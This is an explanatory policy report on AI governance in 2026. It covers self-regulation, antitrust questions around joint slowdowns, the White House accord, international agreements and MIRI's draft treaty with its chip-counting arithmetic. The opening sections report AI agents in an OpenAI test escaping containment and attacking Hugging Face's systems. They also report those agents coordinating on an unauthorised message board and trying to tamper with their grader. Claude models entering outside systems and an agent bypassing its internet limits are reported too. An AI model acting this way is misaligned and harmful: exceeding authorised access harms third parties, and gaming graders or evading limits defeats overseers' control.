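The escape from OpenAI's test in July 2026 involved about 1,200 agents. The company was measuring how well they could exploit software flaws. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. They also tried to tamper with the system grading them. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

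Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The companies were slow to notice. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's first disclosure, on 30 July, covered break-ins that went back to April.

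The companies then slowed some of their work, although no law required it. *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its testers had authorised.

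#### What the pauses are worth as evidence

The best evidence for self-regulation in this record is that OpenAI shelved a planned release because of its own test results, while its rivals could keep selling their products. The companies also told the public a good deal about what had gone wrong, and OpenAI let METR investigate the July attack. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about that attack for long, because Hugging Face had already disclosed it, but that doesn't explain the later disclosures.

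The simple model of the race predicts that a developer will not hold back alone. Executives at the companies that paused may have been alarmed, and they also had investors to think about. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially for a stock market listing that summer, according to the French technology site Clubic. OpenAI has since postponed its listing to 2027, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, linked to growing worries about safety. A company that is about to sell shares has much to lose from another break-in. The pauses may therefore be weaker evidence of how developers will behave when they are watched less closely.

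Each company also decided for itself what to pause, for how long and when it was safe to resume. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing its August pause. Nobody outside the company had the authority to judge whether two weeks was enough.

A company can tighten its written safety policies within weeks, far faster than a legislature can act, but it can loosen them just as quickly. After the July attack, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, Axios reported. Anthropic had loosened its own rules five months before the attack.

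### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development, which left less time for safety research between model generations, and that the July attack had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate. He proposed three steps, which Holland & Knight describe.

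- *Embedded evaluators.* Independent organisations such as METR would work inside each developer, with much the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company was following its safety procedures and report incidents as they happened. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks.
- *Coordination among democracies.* Developers in democratic countries would agree on common limits. A model that could break into software on its own at a certain rate, for example, would need to pass agreed safety checks before its developer could train it further or release it. The limits might also apply to the computing power used in training, or to the use of AI to improve AI.
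- *Global coordination.* Other governments, including undemocratic ones, would join, with inspections to verify that everyone complied. Amodei acknowledged that this would be the hardest step.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other developers, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company can do this alone, and an evaluator with access to its systems might notice an escape sooner. But the evaluator can only report, and the company decides how to respond. Amodei did not think voluntary cooperation was enough. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he called regulating all US frontier developers the most effective way to slow down, because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.

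Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because customers will not buy a dangerous product and a company that sells one will fall behind. He compared developers to a carmaker, which can refuse to sell faster cars until it has made them safe and still work on building better ones. He also cited Meta's decision to delay one of its Muse models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

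Zuckerberg's argument is strongest when the people harmed are customers. Hugging Face, however, was neither testing OpenAI's research model nor paying for it. Similarly, Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents at its members' plants but not the pollution that reached their neighbours.

### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly welcomed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to a private deal, but not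 to companies asking the government for regulation or even for an exemption from competition law.

The plaintiffs' first difficulty will be proving that there was a deal. Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one. But the lawsuit raises a question that companies would have to answer before making any real pacing agreement.

#### The case that it is

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means courts do not consider justifications for them. These include price fixing and agreements between competitors whose only purpose is to produce less.

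Holland & Knight warn that a court could put pacing in that category, where a safety argument would probably fail. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers have made this more likely by the way they talk. Competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and the developers have presented slower output as the goal.

In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court ruled, in effect, that an industry may not defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Amodei's argument that competition makes AI developers hurry is uncomfortably similar to the engineers' argument.

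#### The case that it is not

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes the opposite view, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, presumably because a disaster would damage the whole market. He relies on the doctrine of *ancillary restraints*, which lets competitors accept a restriction if it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. If developers designed a safety test together and agreed not to release a model that failed it, any delay would be a side effect of the testing.

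The antitrust risk therefore depends largely on what the companies agree to. Amodei's proposed checkpoints look fairly defensible, since each company could pass them as fast as it was able to. A shared ceiling on computing power looks much more like a production quota. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly treats exchanging reports of incidents, weaknesses and misuse as relatively safe, and talks about release dates, investment in training or the pace of development as riskier. A company that slows down on its own does not raise this problem.

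Companies that cooperate on precautions can also end up agreeing to limit them. The European Commission fined car manufacturers about $1 billion because they had collaborated on emissions technology and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the antitrust division, warns that AI developers could face similar accusations if they agreed not to adopt safety measures. A common standard is less risky if every member remains free to exceed it.

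#### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between developers or to grant a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). By October, the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

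Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies might use it to keep newcomers out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the request a pretext for building a cartel, and Trump himself rejected the calls for regulation. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Senator Josh Hawley answered "no, no, no" to proposals for an exemption, more collaboration and a role for companies in writing the rules. Hawley wants to make developers liable for the harm their agents do. Hanley and Rao (2026) also dismissed the request as a ruse in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

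Most specialists seem to want the authorities to explain what competition law allows, rather than exempt AI companies from it. This was the most common answer in a small poll of competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One of the experts pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that harmed competition. The Chamber is a business lobby, but Jonathan Kanter and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under President Biden, also see no need for an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies are already free to do more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

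The government has issued official guidance before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, mentioned that statement and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The department can also tell a company in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. These assurances bind only the agency that gives them. They might persuade a judge, but they would not prevent a lawsuit like the one in California.

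The critics are right that companies could abuse an exemption, especially if they set the limits in private. But the guidance they prefer can protect only information sharing and perhaps common tests. An explicit agreement on pace, which Amodei thinks the situation requires, would remain legally dangerous for companies. Only the government could safely impose a common pace, and in September 2026 the Trump administration did not want to.

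### The White House accord

The administration instead persuaded Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI (which some reports call SpaceXAI) to sign a two-page voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. Duball observes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States therefore kept to self-regulation. CNA reported that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on 3 December to dates for the accord's four layers of control.

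| Layer | What each company should have | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including checks that they do not break into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
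| External auditor | An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is easier to check than the 2023 commitments because it sets dates. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor. The accord also reflects the summer's incidents, since it covers models that enter other systems during training. But companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, as Faisal notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). The accord doesn't require anyone to slow down, and each company sets its own minimum standards.

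Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). But the four layers rely on each company's own staff, auditor and directors to check it, and its rivals see nothing. INPO, by contrast, sent employees of other nuclear operators into each plant. The six companies did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could raise the antitrust problem again.

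Another weakness is that Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, and neither did any developer outside the United States.

#### Who counts as an auditor

The accord does not define a qualified auditor, independence or a conflict of interest. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, ask it to examine only a few of them, and publish the favourable result. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, state what they left out and have their own work independently reviewed. She runs a company that sells such audits and would probably gain from stricter requirements, but she is right that the accord leaves this gap.

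People already disagree about which evaluators are independent. The American Conservative, in its hostile article on Amodei, claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, and that METR has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. An auditor that depends on one client for much of its income has a reason to avoid upsetting it, though neither link would prove that an evaluator had gone easy on Anthropic. Very few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier model.

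Even an honest auditor could check the wrong thing, as Responsible Care's auditors probably did when they certified procedures more than results. The AI auditors should assess whether the controls work, which is a better task in principle, but how well they do it will depend on how much the companies let them see.

### Supervised self-regulation

Thomas proposes to keep the industry's expertise but put the industry under a public authority, as the United States does with stockbrokers. Brokerage firms must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body with more than 3,000 members and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or permanently ban them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. Members can appeal to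 the SEC and then to a federal court.

Rules can also change fairly quickly under this arrangement. A minor change takes effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major revision goes through public comment first and often takes a few months.

For AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join an industry body. Thomas would give that role to the Frontier Model Forum. For example, if a new model scored above a set threshold on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons, its developer would have to run further tests and send the Forum the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend and fine the developer, and the agency could go to court if the Forum did nothing.

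The threshold, test and safeguard all resemble those in the companies' own policies, but the developer could no longer decide alone whether it had complied, or change the rules when they became inconvenient. Its American competitors would have to follow the same rules, which would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge. Because Congress would have authorised the cooperation, the members could also agree on safety standards with much less fear of antitrust lawsuits.

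#### Weaknesses of the model

Financial self-regulation has failed badly at times. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange were avoiding certain price quotations, which kept their profit margins high. FINRA's predecessor, which was responsible for policing those dealers, had not stopped them. The SEC later required the industry's regulators to include more outsiders on their boards. Bernard Madoff, who ran one of the largest frauds in history, had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. Critics complain that FINRA is not open enough about its work and that it keeps the fines it collects, which gives it an interest in imposing them.

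Thomas argues that an AI body would be easier to supervise, because it would have perhaps a dozen members instead of thousands. But those members might be harder to punish. FINRA can ban a brokerage firm with little effect on the market, but suspending a leading AI model would disrupt millions of users. Under Thomas's plan, each developer would also have a seat on the board that makes the rules. He would balance the developers with independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. The FAA had the power to intervene at Boeing but lacked the information to see that it should.

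The leading developers might also write rules that suit themselves. Thomas considers this a minor risk, since a company that can spend billions on training a model can afford to comply. That reasoning is weaker if somebody finds a much cheaper way to build one.

Thomas wrote in April 2026 that his plan was the most politically realistic route to regulation because it offered something to both the industry and its critics. Since then, Hawley has rejected any role for companies in writing the rules, and Trump has said that AI firms should police themselves, so a compromise looks less likely. Even if Congress passed the plan, it could not force a developer in China to join. American companies would no longer need to fear being undercut by one another, but they could still argue that a foreign rival was pulling ahead.

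## What governments have agreed on AI, and what a binding agreement would require

Only an agreement between governments could put American and Chinese companies under the same rules. By early December 2026, governments had passed several binding AI laws at home and signed several joint declarations, but no international agreement limited how companies train their models.

### Rules with legal force

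Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of *general-purpose models*, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer must document how it built and tested the model, inform companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of its training data. If the model counts as a systemic risk, the developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

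The Act covers any developer that offers its model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, so European officials have some power over American companies, much as the FAA has over Mexican airlines. But the Act doesn't limit how capable a model can be. It also gives officials the least control over models that developers use only internally, like the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

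California's law, in force since January 2026, regulates a little more of what developers do internally. The largest developers must publish a safety policy and follow it, report critical incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Frontier safety policies were voluntary for these companies before the law, and each company still writes its own. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than a frontier developer spends on one large training run. Illinois has its own law, SB 315.

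China requires companies to register many generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. These rules mostly concern the content the services produce, and they exempt research that companies do not release.

There is also one treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The International Bar Association called the treaty the first legally binding international treaty on governing AI. The treaty comes into force only once five states, including at least three Council members, have agreed to be bound, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Canada signs Council of Europe AI convention to address global risks*.

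The treaty places only weak limits on private companies. Governments must apply its principles to their own use of AI and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government can apply the same principles or choose other measures it considers appropriate. The treaty also exempts national defence and most research on unreleased systems, so it has little effect on how companies train new models.

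### Declarations, a UN proposal and a hotline

The French-led declaration of 9 November 2026, known as the Paris Call, is unusual because heads of government and company chiefs signed the same text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to install ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, which would cover an accident like the one in July. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agreed to work on a common way of evaluating models, publish non-sensitive results, and share warnings about serious incidents.

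Developers can avoid other commitments in the text more easily. They promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this requires little of a company whose own government has no such standards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the signatories did not agree on a common limit to risk.

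The Dutch government's copy of the declaration lists nine governments and nine companies. Two weeks later, President Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to gain access to markets. If the EU adopted that idea, companies that rejected the principles would lose access to its market.

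#### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue where governments can discuss AI. Neither can make rules, but they give more countries a voice. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, 111 of the countries at the first dialogue, in July 2026, had never taken part in a debate on AI.

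On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year. It would include shared approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described the framework as a structure that countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation. Gill said rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents, while the poorest have six. He also cited a call by Norway and Finland to control frontier models, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

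Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted firmer rules and complained that small states often have no say in the ones that affect them. She said that any government buying an AI system should have the right to switch it off. She also thought that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had promised to support the proposed framework.

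#### The United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding if, for instance, one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems, but neither government agreed to give up any AI it wanted to build.

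Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese state news agency's account, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

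Without a written text, nobody can tell what counts as a major operation, or whether an officer who takes two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless somebody defined which decisions must stay with people. The White House did put in writing a narrower understanding that Xi and President Biden had reached in November 2024, on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

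The Shenzhen understanding concerns armed forces' use of AI, so it does not restrict how companies develop the technology. Bessent said the understanding would not affect competition between the two countries. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

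The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, has published one of the most detailed proposals for a binding agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's researchers define *superintelligence* as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they think building it with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Many other experts consider this much less likely, but the researchers argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt, possibly for decades. Some legal details come from an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders.

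#### What it bans

Governments would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about four times that much for R1, a model near the frontier in 2025. Companies could no longer train new models on that scale, but they could keep running the models they already had.

Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval in advance. Under the earlier version, the developer would submit its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. If the inspectors neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days, the run could go ahead. They could stop it later if the model showed worrying abilities. Smaller runs would need no approval. The governing council could allow runs above 10^24 operations for specific purposes, such as medicine or self-driving cars, by a two-thirds vote.

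A developer could try to get around the limit by training an old model further. The earlier version therefore caps extra training of existing models at 10^23 operations.

The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. The MIRI researchers admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is practical here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these people, encourage whistleblowers and use their intelligence services to check for secret work.

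#### Who inspects, and what follows a breach

The earlier version would create an international agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, but each council member would have one vote and a majority could order a challenge inspection, so no great power could block one alone.

The later paper puts the United States and China in charge as the first members of a council that other countries could join. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and the two governments would also check on each other independently. This arrangement reflects where most frontier AI development takes place, but if one of the two accused the other of cheating, neither could outvote the other.

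Members would first respond to a breach with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could take other steps to disrupt the offender's project. The researchers compare these steps with past interventions against countries that broke arms control agreements, so they seem to have sabotage or military force in mind. They would allow the same response to a country that had never joined, because they think one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everybody.

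### Counting chips

Governments can count the chips that companies use to train AI. A frontier developer needs thousands of these chips, which are expensive and have few other uses. Nvidia designs most of them, one Taiwanese company manufactures most of the advanced ones, and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to print their finest patterns. Large data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Chips are separate objects, so counting them avoids the measurement errors inspectors face at plutonium plants.

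The MIRI draft measures computing capacity in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. Anyone with chips totaling more than 16 H100s in capacity would have to keep them in a declared building under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Under the earlier version, governments would have 120 days to find all groups of chips above this limit and move them to declared sites.

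Suppose somebody keeps 16 chips at home and uses them to train a model in secret. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they work at 40% of their maximum speed. Together they perform

16 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second.

To reach the limit they would need

10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. With 100,000 chips, the same calculation gives about seven hours.

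| Chips | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The limit on chips therefore makes the limit on training much easier to enforce. Inspectors can mostly ignore people with a few chips and concentrate on large groups of chips. But they would also have to find fairly small hidden stocks, because a thousand chips could exceed the training limit within a month. At the same price, those chips would cost about $31 million, which many governments and companies can afford. They would need only a megawatt or two of electricity, so an ordinary industrial building could conceal them.

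#### Breaking out in the open

Another danger is that a country with 100,000 chips under inspection could expel the inspectors and exceed the limit within about seven hours. That would not give it superintelligence, which would presumably need far more training. Nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, but if the threshold were 10^27 operations, the same chips would take almost ten months to reach it, and other countries would have time to respond.

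The MIRI researchers considered proposing that countries destroy the chips and the factories that make them, which a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

#### Seeing what a chip is doing

The same chips can train a new model or answer questions with an old one, so inspectors need to know how a data centre is using them. At first, inspectors would probably need continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the monitoring and reduce the number of inspections. These devices are at an early stage of development, and an owner whose chips nobody had located could decline to install the necessary software.

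### Better algorithms and scattered chips

A fixed limit on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that each year developers need only about a third as much computation to reach the same level of ability. After three years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take 1/27 as many, or about 3.7 × 10^22, and the person with 16 chips could train it in 68 days instead of five years. To make the training take five years again, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to less than one. That would mean monitoring ordinary computers, which the researchers consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

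Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the necessary computation by a factor of seven. Such progress is the main argument for restricting research as well as chips. Without limits on research, an agreement might gain some years, but it would become harder to enforce each year. Like the EU's threshold, a limit on training would not cover the computation used to run a model.

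Someone could also evade the limit by spreading chips across many buildings. For example, 100 rooms with 16 chips each would all be below the limit, but if the chips could work together as efficiently as in one data centre, they would reach 10^24 operations in 18 days. Ordinary internet connections would slow them down considerably, but engineers are getting better at training models across distant sites. The earlier draft covers this case by treating chips that work together as one group, wherever they are, though inspectors would have to detect the connection to apply that rule.

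Chips sold before an agreement are another problem. The MIRI researchers would trace them through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence. Some people argue that inspectors can ignore these chips because new ones will soon far outnumber them, but the MIRI researchers reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

Part of that work may begin without a treaty. Members of Congress are negotiating whether a defence bill due by the end of 2026 should include closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The tracking is meant to enforce American export controls, but the records could later help inspectors find chips.

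### Less drastic agreements

Other researchers want governments to agree on something less drastic than a halt.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who checks | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | All training above 10^24 operations, and some research | International inspectors and national intelligence services | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Conditional treaty | Large models that auditors judge too dangerous | A network of national AI safety institutes | An order to pause |
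| AI agency with chip controls | Whatever each country's approved regulations restrict | An international agency that monitors national rules | No imports of advanced chips |
| Certification of countries | Civilian AI that falls short of minimum standards | An international body that audits governments | Loss of trade |

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers could continue to train models above a set amount of computation, but auditors would examine the models, their security and the company's management. If the auditors found an unacceptable risk, the safety institutes could stop the work. Governments would lose much less than under a halt if the danger never arrived, so they might sign the treaty sooner. But the auditors would have to recognise the danger in time, and the MIRI researchers argue that nobody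 can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. They also argue that once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains such models.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes leaving most regulation to individual countries. An international agency would check that their rules met a common standard, and countries without approved rules could not import advanced chips. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The threat of losing chip imports would be most effective against countries that cannot make such chips themselves, including China, which is trying hard to develop that ability.

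Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that an international organisation should certify countries, much as aviation auditors do. Participating countries would refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries chips. The auditors would mainly examine each country's regulator, so they would need to see fewer company secrets than MIRI's inspectors would.

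Certification would share the weaknesses of the aviation system it is based on. A certified regulator could still miss a dangerous design, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, and a small country could hardly give up American AI products to punish the United States.

### Would the United States and China sign?

The most obvious objection to these plans is that the two countries that matter most don't want them. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, although he added that people had to watch it carefully. The MIRI researchers acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

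The two governments would also give up different things. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an estimate in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026). An equal limit on training would remove that lead, as the MIRI researchers admit. China has fewer advanced chips, and Bessent thinks the chips it makes are probably many years behind. It might suspect that an American plan to count and restrict chips was another way to keep it behind. The Soviet Union had similar doubts about the Baruch Plan.

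Neither the United States nor China would gain much safety by stopping advanced AI development alone. MIRI researchers estimate that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If both countries stopped and no one else did, developers elsewhere would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. The researchers expect that the two countries together could persuade or pressure nearly every other government to join them.

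To address the lack of political will, they propose proceeding in stages, starting with transparency and other measures that build trust. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could be one such measure. They also think leaders would act if they understood the danger, but that claim is harder to test. Trump and Xi have both spoken of risks from AI, but each also wants his country to lead.

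American politics may be moving toward limits on AI development. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei called for the government to have the power to halt development of a model too dangerous to contain. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote the same day that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. A president would need the power to stop American companies in order to carry out a treaty limiting training, so a law granting that power would remove one obstacle to such a treaty.

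### Secrets and surveillance

Inspectors who examine training code and data, some of them from rival countries, may learn a company's most valuable secrets. Governments would worry even more about inspections of data centres that do military work. A stolen model works as well as the original, as do the living cell strains that drug companies feared losing to biological weapons inspectors.

If Anyone Builds It proposes that inspectors see a developer's data only under supervision, and that the agency record who had access and share nothing with other governments unless it finds a violation. These precautions would reduce the risk of leaks but not remove it, and the later paper lists leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's drawbacks. Developers could avoid this kind of inspection by training only below 10^22 operations, but a company that wanted to build competitive models would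 not willingly accept that limit.

Some critics also fear that the agreement would help authoritarian governments, because officials would know where the computing power was, approve training runs and monitor researchers. The MIRI researchers agree that governments could abuse these powers and suggest narrow legal authority and international oversight. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that succeeded in controlling a superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has less reason to accept the risk of government abuse.

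### Enforcing a rule against a great power

Economic sanctions could hurt a small country that needs foreign chips, but they would have much less effect on the United States or China. An attack on either country's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. Finke therefore assumes that the main penalty for a great power that cheated would be damage to its reputation. That damage would matter more if the country still wanted to trade with the others, and less if it expected advanced AI to make it richer and stronger than all of them.

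Governments might be able to enforce an agreement without relying on threats by fitting AI data centres with locks that need digital keys from several countries. Any one of those countries could then stop the others' work by withholding its key. Nobody has built such a system on the necessary scale. Each government would also be giving a rival the means to switch off computers that its economy depended on, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

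### How an agreement would end

A halt would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones, so governments will want to know when development can resume. Finke studied earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none included conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most only set out how a single country can leave.

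Finke considers several ways to decide when to raise the limit on training.

- *A fixed date.* Everyone can see when it arrives, but it says nothing about whether AI has become safer. Developers could also spend the last months preparing to race.
- *A period without serious incidents.* Governments could measure this fairly easily. But somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose, and good behaviour by weak models is poor evidence about stronger ones.
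- *Agreement among experts.* A council of scientists could judge whether safety research had advanced far enough. This might be the most accurate test, but governments would have to accept a judgement on which their economies and armies might depend.
- *A single global project.* Governments could allow more training once they had set up a joint developer under their control. It could proceed carefully because it would have no rivals, but few governments would want to create anything so powerful.

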